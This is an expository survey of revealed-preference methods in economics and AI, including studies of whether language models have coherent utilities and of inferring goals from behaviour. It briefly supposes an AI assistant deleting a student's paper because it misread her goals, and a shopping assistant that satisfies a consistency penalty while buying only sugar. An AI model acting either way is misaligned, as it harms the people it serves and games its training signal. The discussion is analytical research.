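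*The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* reviews findings of similar effects in choices between gambles, in visual judgments, in animals and in slime mould. But in 2014, Frederick, Lee and Baskin argued that for consumer products the effect may occur only when every feature is described by a number. It usually disappeared when people could taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room. Yang and Lynn also had trouble reproducing it. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy should not be expected to work if people don't notice that the target is better than the decoy, or if they already strongly prefer one of the other two options.

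Even when the effect appears on average, it may not apply to most people. In an experiment with 38 people in *Attraction to similar options* (2020), participants chose the target 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Only seven participants had rates significantly different from 50%, and two of those chose the target less than half the time.

Some studies that report a decoy effect may not have tested the regularity condition. Suppose people choose each of two products half the time, and after the experimenter adds a decoy they choose the target 48% of the time, the other product 42% and the decoy 10%. They now choose the target more often than the other product, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. But the target's share has fallen from 50% to 48%, so the regularity condition still holds. *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute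 decision-making* (2022) therefore proposes separate measures for the two conditions.

A newer explanation is that people treat the decoy as a clue. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* (2025) reports experiments in which the decoy effect was larger the better the manipulated feature predicted the outcome people cared about. The paper doesn't claim that this explanation replaces earlier ones, but it may help explain why the effect is strong in some experiments and absent in others. If a decoy gives people useful information, they may choose the target more often because their beliefs have changed, even though their tastes haven't.

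### Response times

If Ana chooses coffee over tea on 60 mornings out of 100, coffee need not have the higher average utility for her. Coffee might be better by one unit on those 60 mornings and tea by two units on the other 40, which would make tea better by 0.2 units on average. An observer who sees only the frequencies cannot rule this out without assuming something about how her utilities vary.

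The time Ana takes to choose can help, because people usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. If she chooses tea quickly and coffee slowly, that suggests tea is much better on some mornings and coffee only slightly better on the rest. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, turn this idea into a test. Here the observer checks whether, for every time limit, Ana chooses coffee within that limit at least as often as tea. If she does, then coffee is better by any given amount or more at least as often as tea is. Coffee's average utility must therefore be at least as high as tea's, whatever the distribution of the noise.

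If the observer makes the stronger assumption that the noise is symmetric, they can use response times to infer preferences between options that the agent has never compared directly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also show that standard random utility models, and a standard psychological model in which people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold, produce response times that pass the test.

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) apply the same idea to cycles. If errors caused most cycles, at least some of the choices in them should be slow, because people make more errors and choose more slowly when they are close to indifferent. They examined cycles formed by participants' most frequent choices in two earlier experiments, and counted a choice as fast if it took less than that participant's median time. Every choice was fast in 54% of the cycles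 in one experiment and 90% in the other.

That calculation is only a rough guide. Their formal test counts a cycle as a real violation of transitivity only if response times reveal a preference at every step. Jim's adviser would pass as transitive. Suppose each place is worth one unit less to her than the next closer one. On Mondays and Fridays she prefers the alumni centre to the library by one unit, but on Wednesdays she prefers the library by two. She should therefore choose the library faster than she chooses the alumni centre, so response times would not reveal a preference for the alumni centre. More generally, average utilities can't form a cycle, so no mixture of transitive preferences can produce a cycle that the test counts as a real violation.

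Alós-Ferrer and colleagues still find a substantial number of violations in both experiments. The most common violation is to accept a series of small trade-offs but reject the combined result, as Tversky's students seemed to do. For example, someone may repeatedly give up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then give up a large part of that chance to get the money back.

Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Commentary: “Neural signatures of intransitive preferences”*, objected that the original analysis of one of these experiments used an index of intransitivity that was not based on a model of how people choose. The response-time test doesn't use that index, but it assumes that a stronger preference leads to a faster choice. A participant who clicks quickly because she is bored or is following a simple rule could appear to have strong preferences that she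 doesn't have.

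## Whether language models choose as if they had utility functions

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An experimenter can give a model the same choice hundreds of times, each time in a new session so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Few experiments on people come close to this. But the experimenter still has to decide which questions count as the same, and models often answer differently when only the wording or the order of the options changes.

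### Budgets and values

*Revealed Rationality* recounts that in 2023 Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 budget problems about risk, time, food and sharing with others. The model's average CCEI was above 0.997, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. However, each problem had only two goods, and there were relatively few budgets. In 2025, Wen found that assigning a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made its choices substantially less consistent with GARP.

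In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected models' stated preferences across many scenarios and tested whether a single utility function could account for them. For example, suppose a model compares ten outcomes in all 45 pairs. An observer can fit ten utilities to some of the answers and check how many of the others they predict. If the answers were arbitrary, the fitted utilities would predict the rest no better than a coin toss.

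Mazeika and colleagues report that preferences became more coherent as models became more capable, and that larger models largely satisfied the axioms of expected utility. They also found that some of the models' values were undesirable. They propose a research programme to measure the values implicit in a model's choices (utility analysis) and to try to change them (utility control).

Other researchers have found less coherence. According to *Revealed Rationality*, stress tests by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar in 2026 found substantial incoherence, so the strength of the original finding is still in dispute. Also in 2026, Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, though models that did more reasoning before answering violated them less.

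### Choices of a single token

Language models generate text in units called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and draws the next token at random with probability

P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / (the sum of e^(uⱼ/τ) over every token j).

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and τ is the *temperature*, which controls how random the draw is. This is Luce's rule, also known as the conditional logit model, with logits in place of utilities. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) use this match to measure preferences. They instruct a model to answer a question with a single letter, A or B, and treat the letter as its choice.

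To calculate Ana's utilities from her choices, the observer had to assume something about the randomness in them. When a language model's weights are public, the observer can read the logits directly.

The choices match Luce's rule exactly because of how the program draws tokens, whatever the logits are. Within one prompt, the logits always put A and B in some order, so the choices reveal a stable preference only if the logits are consistent across different prompts.

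Buchanan and Foster tested this in June 2026 on twelve models that answer without reasoning first. The options were investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. Many models favour whichever option comes first, so Buchanan and Foster also presented menus with the two portfolios swapped. Suppose portfolio x's logit is 3 higher than portfolio y's when x comes first, but only 1 higher when y comes first. The average, 2, measures how much the model favours x, and the remaining 1 is the advantage of coming first.

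After this correction, every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk over one that was worse in both respects. Their choices among three portfolios were transitive at least 95% of the time, except for Claude 4.5 Haiku's, which were transitive 86% of the time.

The models did worse on two other tests. In one, A and B were the same portfolio, so a model with no bias would pick each letter equally often. The other added a third portfolio clearly worse than both originals. Under Luce's rule, this should leave the odds between the originals unchanged. On both tests, a score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means the odds were off by a factor of three.

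| Model | Transitivity | Identical portfolios | Adding a worse portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

Always picking the first of two identical portfolios does no harm, so the low scores in the third column are not alarming by themselves. The last column is more serious, but a change in the odds violates Luce's rule, not necessarily the regularity condition.

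These two scores also depend on how decisive a model is. A model that picked letters almost at random would score close to 1 on both. Llama 3.1 is much less decisive than Gemma 4, since an extra percentage point of expected return raises a portfolio's logit by about 0.04 in Llama and 1.5 in Gemma. If we convert their average scores in the last column into returns, adding the worse portfolio shifts Llama's comparison by roughly four percentage points and Gemma's by roughly two. Llama is therefore less stable than Gemma by that measure, even though it has the best score in the table.

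### Order, wording and forced choice

Buchanan and Foster also fitted a utility function to each model's choices,

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. Every model had a positive β, from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.011 for Ministral 3 (8B). For the seven models with public weights, the formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the logits. Those figures come from menus that the experimenters selected to make β easy to estimate. On randomly selected menus, the share fell to between 48% and 71%.

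The estimates also depend on wording. When the prompt listed the same information in a compact format instead of full sentences, Ministral's β fell from 0.011 to 0.004. If one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%, that drop is enough to give the riskier portfolio the higher utility instead of the safer one. For Llama 3.1 (8B), the compact format lowered β from 0.0091 to 0.00015, a much larger difference than any between the twelve models under the original wording. An observer who used only one prompt could easily mistake the effect of wording for a model's attitude to risk.

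The order in which options are presented matters most when the choice is close. In Buchanan and Foster's appendix, models with public weights never picked the same position after two portfolios swapped places if one portfolio was better on both return and risk. They did so in 14% of cases when one portfolio offered a higher return for more risk, and in 42% when the fitted utilities were about equal. These results contradict Buchanan and Foster's statement that position affects choices only between identical portfolios. Averaging over both orders removes a constant advantage for the first position, but it also makes the model appear to have a clear preference in cases where its answer would depend on the order.

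Asking for an explanation first made the estimated position effect larger in four small models, and in one of them the effect also changed direction. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning improves compliance with the axioms, but they tested different models on different axioms, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Forced choice also makes it hard to test whether a model's preferences are complete. Buchanan and Foster measure completeness by the probability that a model answers with one of the permitted letters, and most models score close to 1. This shows that the models follow instructions, but someone who could not compare two careers would also write A or B if no other answer were allowed. *Utility Engineering* also relies on answers to choice questions, so order, wording and forced choice could affect its results in the same ways.

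### Putting a price on preferences

Developers sometimes use a language model to estimate a customer's utility function from a description of what the customer wants. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether models' estimates are consistent with one another. These estimates concern the customer's preferences, so they provide no direct evidence about any preferences the model may have.

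Suppose a model estimates that a customer would pay at most $300 for one hotel room and $240 for another. If both rooms cost $200, the price of the first would have to rise by $60 to make the customer indifferent between them. If the model answers $25 when asked directly for that increase, no pair of values for the rooms fits all three answers.

Ford and colleagues asked six models 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times each. For each model, they divided the questions into nine groups by product and customer description, and tested whether one utility function could explain the average answers in each group. They rejected this in all nine groups for five models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B) and in four groups for Qwen 3.6 27B. Qwen was not necessarily more consistent, because it had the largest average misfit for hotels.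 Its answers may have varied too much for the test to detect the inconsistencies.

A statistical test can reject a utility function over a difference of a few cents, so the size of the misfit matters too. The typical error of the best-fitting utility function was 2% to 6% of the average price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 12.5% of the comparisons between the two kinds of question, the answers clearly favoured opposite offers, so a developer's choice of question could change what the customer buys.

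The test assumes that an extra dollar always matters equally to the customer. That is reasonable for a cheap flight but less so for an apartment that would use up most of someone's income. Ford and colleagues also did not test human subjects. People give inconsistent answers about what they would pay too, so without that comparison the study can't show whether a model's estimates are worse than the human judgments they might replace.

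### General principles and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the principles models endorse in general with the choices they make in particular cases. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and put each to the models in ten different wordings. They then described specific situations and asked the models to choose between two options. If a model endorses a principle in 90% of the general questions but follows it in 50% of the specific situations, the deviation between the two is 0.4.

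The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 reversed completely, with a deviation of 1. Its average deviation was highest on questions about reciprocity, at 0.62, compared with 0.29 for Gemini.

Some of these gaps may not be inconsistencies. One general question is whether people put physical attractiveness before financial success when choosing a partner. In the matching situation, the model takes the role of Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000, and says which of two women he likes. A model could answer correctly about people in general and give a different answer for Peter without contradicting itself. Gu and colleagues call the answer for Peter a revealed preference, but both questions are hypothetical, so neither answer shows what a model would do in a task with real consequences.

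### From answers to wants

A language model could give coherent answers because it has developed a value system that shapes its decisions, or merely because it parrots opinions from its training text. *Utility Engineering* leans towards the first explanation because it finds that models' preferences are coherent. But the training text contains many widely shared rankings, such as health above illness, and a model that reproduced them more accurately would also look more coherent, whether or not it had goals of its own.

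Finding utilities in the logits does not settle the question either. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a model assigns a high logit to the token for Paris. The same mathematics lets us call that logit a utility, but this gives us no reason to think the model wants Paris to be the capital.

A utility function fitted to a model's answers summarizes a pattern in its output. Whatever explains the pattern, it can matter a great deal to someone who lets the model choose investments. There would be stronger evidence that the model has goals if utilities fitted to its one-letter answers also predicted what it does with other wordings, in other roles, and when it acts over many steps. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the preferences they measured persist through long deliberation or outside portfolio choice.

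### GARP as a check and a training signal

In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes using GARP to evaluate and train models. A developer would generate budget problems, have the model solve them, and penalize it by 1 − CCEI. Nobody needs to supply correct answers, because the penalty depends only on how consistent the model's choices are with one another. The developer can also describe the same problem in several ways, so that contradictions caused by wording also raise the penalty. Andrews suggests giving the model the same role throughout each batch of problems, since different roles may call for different choices.

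The CCEI can miss violations of GARP. Suppose a shopper passes up a bundle that costs $3 less than the one she buys. On her next trip, she buys the bundle she passed up, when her first purchase would have cost exactly the same. She violates GARP, but shrinking her budgets by any amount removes the violation, so her CCEI is 1. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if the developer draws prices at random from a continuous range and the model always spends its whole budget. He proposes similar penalties for inconsistent probabilities and for choices that no combination of beliefs and risk-averse utility can explain, but he reports no experiments with any of them.

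In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) use GARP to create training data instead. Their model is Chronos-2, which forecasts series of numbers and is not a language model. They simulated 50,000 shoppers, each making 50 purchases of three goods. They drew bundles at random and kept a bundle only if the shopper's record still satisfied GARP. After training on these records, the model predicted the choices of 154 real people in an investment experiment. It used 35 of each person's choices to forecast up to 15 more.

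The training reduced the average error by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over the next five, ten or fifteen choices. Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP, so the training can help even when people are not fully consistent. But Aguiar and Kashaev did not compare their model with one trained on simulated shoppers who violate GARP. Even shoppers who divide their money at random buy less of a good, on average, when its price rises, and their spending always adds up to the budget. The model may have learned mostly these simpler facts rather than GARP.

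A model can also satisfy GARP by maximizing a utility function the developer did not intend. A shopping assistant told to buy healthy food could buy as much sugar as possible every time and never violate GARP. Training it to reduce 1 − CCEI would not correct this, because the penalty would already be zero. An assistant could also get a penalty of zero by dividing every budget equally among the goods, whatever the customer asked for.

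Buchanan and Foster's last experiment shows that two consistent models can treat risk very differently. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow their utility formula, with β set to 0.0001 in one and 0.0045 in the other. On menus outside the training data, the estimates of β were 0.000087 and 0.00456, and the transitivity scores were 1.000 and 0.958. Both copies were highly consistent, but one penalized risk about fifty times as heavily as the other. Which copy should manage someone's savings depends on how that person feels about risk.

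## Separating tastes from beliefs and mistakes

Someone might leave home without an umbrella because she doesn't mind getting wet, expects a dry day, or overlooked the umbrella by the door, so her choice alone may not show what she wants. Most of the methods described so far avoid this ambiguity by telling the agent the odds and assuming that she notices every option and picks the best one, apart from random slips.

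### The same bets from different beliefs

Suppose Nadia can bet on tomorrow's weather. Each bet pays her a dollars if it rains and b dollars if it stays dry, and she always takes the bet with the highest value of a/2 + b/2. She may think rain has probability 1/2 and value money equally in either weather. Or she may think rain has probability only 1/4, but value a dollar three times as much when it rains as when it stays dry, because she will need a taxi in the rain.

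| Probability of rain | Utility of x dollars if it rains | Utility of x dollars if dry | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | x | x | (1/2)a + (1/2)b |
| 1/4 | 2x | (2/3)x | (1/4)(2a) + (3/4)(2/3)b = (1/2)a + (1/2)b |

Each bet has the same value under both explanations, so no bet can show which is correct. Economists call utility *state-dependent* when the value of an outcome depends on which state of the world occurs. If an observer allows this, any probabilities above zero will fit Nadia's bets. Her bets reveal only the product of probability and utility in each state, which stays the same if one is halved and the other doubled.

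We can't tell the two explanations apart by watching her respond to news either. If a forecast doubles the odds of rain, they go from 1:1 to 2:1 under the first explanation and from 1:3 to 2:3 under the second. In both cases, she will now bet as if a dollar in the rain is worth twice as much as a dollar in dry weather.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives a probability distribution from choices, but the distribution is unique only among explanations that give each outcome the same utility in every state. Savage required agents to rank outcomes the same way in every state. He also required that an agent who would rather win one prize if it rains than if it stays dry have the same preference for any other prize. Nadia meets both conditions under either explanation, since she always prefers more money and never minds which weather a prize depends on. Using the theorem therefore means choosing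 the first explanation by convention, even if the second is true.

*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) also argues that choices between bets don't identify an agent's beliefs, even when some state-independent utility function fits those choices. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) suggests that economists often miss this because they don't distinguish an agent's actual beliefs from the unique beliefs that a model assigns to the agent.

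Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 1990 that the convention can give conflicting answers. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will be worth 100 yen if one party wins an election and 150 yen if the other wins. An agent is indifferent between winning a dollar if the first party wins and winning a dollar if the second does. If dollars have the same utility whoever wins, she thinks the parties are equally likely to win. But she must also be indifferent between 100 yen if the first party wins and 150 yen if the second does, since each is worth a dollar. If yen have the same utility whoever wins, and each extra yen adds the same amount, she gives the first party a 60% chance. Her choices don't show which currency the observer should treat as having constant utility.

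The economist Edi Karni has also argued that nothing in an agent's choices supports the convention that utility does not depend on events. The convention is particularly doubtful for health insurance, where someone who pays a lot for cover against blindness may think blindness likely, or may expect to need more money if he goes blind. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) gives axioms within Savage's framework that allow utility to depend on events, but the probabilities are then no longer unique.

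### Ways to recover beliefs

If Nadia fully trusted a forecast that put the chance of rain at 1/4, her bets would show which explanation was right. Under the first explanation, she would now value a dollar in dry weather three times as much as one in the rain, while under the second she would bet as before.

*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) uses a similar idea. It supplements ordinary bets with preferences between lotteries that state the odds of the weather as well as the prize, such as a 50% chance of rain with $10 and a 50% chance of dry weather with $5. These preferences show what money is worth to Nadia in each kind of weather, so the observer can work out her probabilities from her bets. The probabilities are unique for the states in which she cares which prize she gets. But an experimenter cannot set the chance of rain, so Nadia would have to say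 what she would choose hypothetically.

The details of the extra evidence can affect whether the answer is unique. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) compares an approach of this kind with an earlier one by Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, which requires the observer to pick an auxiliary probability arbitrarily and does not guarantee a unique answer.

In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, Tsakas (2022) proposes asking about a proxy, an event the agent has no stake in once she knows the state. For Nadia, this might be whether the local museum is busy tomorrow. If a bet on the museum counts only when it rains, a dollar is worth the same to her whether the museum is busy or not, so the bet reveals her belief about the museum given rain. Tsakas proves that these conditional beliefs about a suitable proxy are enough to identify her beliefs about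 the weather.

Suppose she thinks the museum has an 80% chance of being busy if it rains and a 20% chance if it stays dry. If the observer knows that she puts the overall chance at 35%, the observer can work out that she gives rain a probability of 1/4, because 1/4 × 80% + 3/4 × 20% = 35%. Once the observer knows her beliefs, the observer can infer from her bets that a dollar is worth three times as much to her in the rain. *Belief identification by proxy* calls this a duality, since identifying beliefs and identifying the relative value of money in different states amount to the same problem.

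### Beliefs in asset demand

Investors' purchases can identify beliefs if utility doesn't depend on the state. Kubler and Polemarchakis (2015), in *The identification of beliefs from asset demand*, consider an investor who divides her wealth between spending now and buying assets that pay out next year. She maximizes

u(x₀) + β Σ πₛ u(xₛ),

where x₀ is her consumption now, xₛ is her consumption next year in state s, πₛ is the probability she gives that state, and β is the weight she puts on next year. The observer knows how her purchases respond to small changes in prices and wealth, but not what she believes about the assets' payoffs or her future income.

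Her beliefs can still be impossible to recover. Suppose u is the logarithm, she has no other income next year, and the only asset is risky. She then invests a fraction β/(1 + β) of her wealth whatever she believes. If β is 1, she invests half her wealth whether she expects the asset to double in value or to halve. A higher return adds a constant to the logarithm of next year's consumption, so it doesn't affect the best amount to invest. If her utility is quadratic instead, only the means, variances and covariances of the payoffs affect her choices, so the observer can't learn anything else about her beliefs.

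Kubler and Polemarchakis first recover the utility function from the way her demand changes with current consumption, assuming that the function is smooth enough for its derivatives at one point to determine the rest. They then prove that two different sets of beliefs cannot produce the same demand if the functions describing her utility from her assets in different states, together with a constant function, are *linearly independent*. This means that no weighted sum of the utility functions is constant unless all the weights are zero, so any change in the probabilities she assigns to the states would change her demand.

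A safe asset is enough to meet this condition if an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption falls to zero. As the investor borrows more, she approaches the point where the lowest income she thinks possible would leave her with nothing. Her reluctance to borrow further depends on that income and how likely she thinks it is. Adding a safe asset therefore solves the problem for the investor with logarithmic utility. But the proof assumes the same utility function in every state, which excludes Nadia's extra need for money in the rain.

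### Options that go unnoticed

Even when an observer knows an agent's beliefs, the agent may pass over an option because she didn't notice it. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that she chooses the best option from a *consideration set*, the options she pays attention to. Without restrictions on this set, the observer could claim that she ignored everything except what she chose, and any ranking would fit her choices.

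They therefore assume that removing an option she hadn't noticed doesn't change which other options she considers. They call a rule for what to consider an *attention filter* if it has this property. Someone who looks only at the first page of search results, or only at the three cheapest suppliers, follows such a rule.

Suppose one shop sells a red bike and a blue bike, and another sells a green one. A buyer checks the stock online and visits the shop with more bikes, or the second shop if both have the same number.

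| Bikes in stock | Shop she visits | Bike she buys |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, green | First | Red |
| Red, blue | First | Red |
| Red, green | Second | Green |
| Blue, green | Second | Green |

Suppose a shopper buys a red bike when red, green and blue bikes are available, but buys the green one when only the blue one is gone. No ranking explains both purchases if she considers every available bike. Suppose instead that she has an attention filter, meaning that removing a bike she hadn't noticed doesn't change which others she notices. Removing the blue bike changed her choice, so she must have noticed it, and since she bought the red one when both were available, she prefers red to blue. Her purchases don't show where green ranks, because they don't show that she ever considered it alongside another bike.

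### Decomposing behaviour into goals and mistakes

Mistakes create a more general problem. Suppose Leo leaves home at 8:10 every weekday and misses the 8:15 bus. Most people would conclude that he wants to catch the bus but underestimates how long the walk takes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what could justify a conclusion like this.

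An agent's *policy* π describes what it does in every situation. A *reward function* R gives each action in each situation a number, according to how much the agent wants it. A *planner* p contains all the agent's skills and biases, and turns the reward function into the policy, so p(R) = π. The observer sees π and has to infer both p and R.

Any reward function can explain any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy. More observations of Leo won't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows his whole policy. These explanations all fit it:

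| Explanation | What Leo wants | How he decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To catch the bus | Sensibly, but he underestimates the walk |
| Rational | To do exactly what he does | He picks the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | To do anything else | He picks the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | Nothing | He follows the same policy whatever the rewards |
| Reversed | To miss the bus | He does what the ordinary planner would do with the opposite goal |

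The rational explanation uses the same construction as the twitching robot example, with a reward of 1 for whatever Leo does and 0 for everything else. The anti-rational explanation reverses the signs of these rewards and assumes that Leo minimizes reward instead of maximizing it.

The rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations of Leo's behaviour are at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation that fits it, so a preference for simplicity gives an observer little reason to reject them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Suppose the shortest program for any explanation that fits Leo is 10,000 bits long. A short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns it into a program for his policy, and a second short instruction can turn the policy into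 any one of the three explanations. If the two instructions add 100 bits in total, each of those explanations needs at most 10,100 bits.

The ordinary explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong Leo's biases are and when they apply. Armstrong and Mindermann mention anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay, and ask why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, as with the Allais paradox, so an explanation has to specify which choices are mistakes, and the policy alone doesn't determine that.

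This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it depends on using a programming language that can express the basic steps briefly. But even if the ordinary explanation were the simplest, the reversed one would be almost as short, because it needs only two sign changes, one in the reward function and one in the planner. An observer therefore cannot tell from simplicity alone whether Leo wants to catch the bus or miss it.

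The difference would matter to someone trying to help him. The helper's *regret* is the amount by which she falls short of the best possible result. If she rules out no reward function, then whatever she does, her regret will be at least half its maximum under some reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

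### Assumptions about mistakes

A common assumption is that people make random errors but choose better actions more often. Luce's rule, which makes this assumption, excludes the anti-rational explanation of Leo's behaviour. It also excludes the indifferent one, because an agent with no preferences would choose every action equally often. But applying the rule makes systematic errors look like preferences. If Leo misses the bus on 18 mornings out of 20, an observer who applies the rule and treats missing the bus as one of Leo's options will conclude that missing it gives him about 2.2 more units of utility than catching it.

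An observer with the wrong theory of a person's mistakes can also attribute strange goals to that person. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that the student cares too much about immediate rewards may conclude that the student enjoys the long nights of writing. An AI assistant that believed this might delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

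If the observer knows an agent's bias, the agent's mistakes can reveal more about its preferences than good decisions do. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent near a hole moves away from it regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so its choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows it is over-optimistic can tell which reward it prefers.

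Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases from behaviour instead of assuming them. They simulated agents that moved around a grid containing good and bad locations. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave too much weight to immediate rewards, and others were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. They used a neural network as the planner.

Even with the network, Shah and colleagues needed assumptions to get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. That alone is not enough, because an agent that always minimizes the opposite reward also plans consistently, so they added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the observer knew the agent's rewards in some tasks, trained the network on those, and then searched for the rewards that best explained the agent's behaviour in other tasks. In the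 other, the observer assumed that the agent was close to optimal.

Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss far outweighed the gain from learning the bias, even when the exact algorithm used a slightly wrong model of the agent. Better networks could reduce that loss, but we would still need assumptions about the agent's goals or competence.

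Evidence other than final choices can also help. Response times can suggest how strong a preference is. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe work by Caplin and Dean that also records what people would choose if they had to stop searching early. If the bike buyer would take blue early in her search but later switches to red, she has probably noticed both and prefers red. An observer could also ask Leo whether he wants to catch the bus. But his answer is also behaviour, and a planner that makes him lie could explain it. The observer has to assume that he is usually honest and knows what he wants, which is often reasonable but doesn't follow from what he says.

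### Judging welfare without a hidden preference

Bernheim and Rangel proposed a way to judge what is better for people without first explaining their behaviour. As Masatlioglu and colleagues describe it, option A is a strict improvement on option B if a person sometimes chooses A when B is available and never chooses B when A is available. If the person sometimes chooses A over B and sometimes B over A, the criterion does not rank them.

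For the bike buyer, the criterion does not rank red against green, because she bought each when the other was in stock. It ranks red above blue, as the attention filter does. But it also ranks green above blue, because she bought green when both were in stock and never bought blue. She might well have preferred the blue bike if she had seen it. Masatlioglu and colleagues give an example in which her choices, interpreted through an attention filter, reveal the opposite of the criterion's ranking.

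Consistent mistakes cause a similar problem. Leo could leave at 8:00 but always leaves at 8:10, so the criterion counts 8:10 as better for him. Bernheim and Rangel accept that if we know someone misunderstands which options are available, we should take that into account. But then we need to know what that person believes and notices, and the criterion was supposed to work without that information.

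### Explaining more and identifying less

Allowing for limited attention explained the bike buyer's reversal, but it makes other people's choices less informative. Suppose another buyer chooses red whenever it is in stock, blue if there is no red, and green only if there is nothing else. If she considers every bike, her choices identify her whole ranking. If the observer allows any attention filter, her choices identify none of the ranking, because she may notice only the bike she buys. The same problem arises with beliefs and mistakes. A broader class of explanations can account for stranger behaviour, but more of those explanations will fit any given set of choices.

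An observer may also be unable to test the assumption that keeps the class narrow. Kübler and colleagues prove that a finite number of purchases can reveal which of two bundles a shopper prefers, but their theorem requires her preferences to be *Lipschitzian*. Roughly, this means that the gap between two nearby indifference curves cannot be vastly wider in one place than in another. They point out that no finite number of purchases could show whether this assumption is true.

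## Inferring reward functions from sequences of actions

A violinist may practise scales because she enjoys them, or because she wants to play well next year. When actions have later consequences, a choice reflects both what the agent gets now and what it expects to get later. To separate the two, the observer tries to infer a reward function that gives only the immediate reward for each action.

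### Rewards over time

Sam lives in town A or town B and decides each month whether to stay or move. The town he is in is the *state*, and staying and moving are his *actions*. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after each action. In Sam's case a move always succeeds. His *discount factor* is 0.9, so a reward next month counts 90% as much as the same reward now. If his monthly rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, he maximizes the expected value of

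r₀ + 0.9r₁ + 0.81r₂ + …

A reward of 1 every month, starting now, is therefore worth 10.

The observer sees where Sam lives and when he moves, but has to infer his rewards. The engineer Rudolf Kalman posed a version of this problem in 1964, and two fields later developed it separately (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Economists call it *dynamic discrete choice*. Rust's 1987 work extended random utility models to sequences of decisions, and economists use such models to predict how people would respond to new policies. For example, Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish households' preferences over cars, then predicted the effects of tax rates that Denmark had never tried.

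Computer scientists call the problem *inverse reinforcement learning*, following Ng and Russell (2000). They often want a reward function that a machine can learn from. In the largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

If Sam never makes mistakes, an observer can learn very little about his reward function from his behaviour. A reward of zero for everything makes all actions equally good, so it fits whatever he does, just as total indifference fits any purchases. Excluding constant rewards doesn't help much, because the observer can still propose a function that rewards Sam for whatever he does, as with the twitching robot.

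Both fields therefore usually assume that choices are noisy and follow Luce's rule, with long-run value in place of utility:

- P(a in state s) = e^Q(s,a) / (the sum of e^Q(s,b) over every action b)
- Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (the average of V over the possible next states)
- V(s) = ln(the sum of e^Q(s,b) over every action b).

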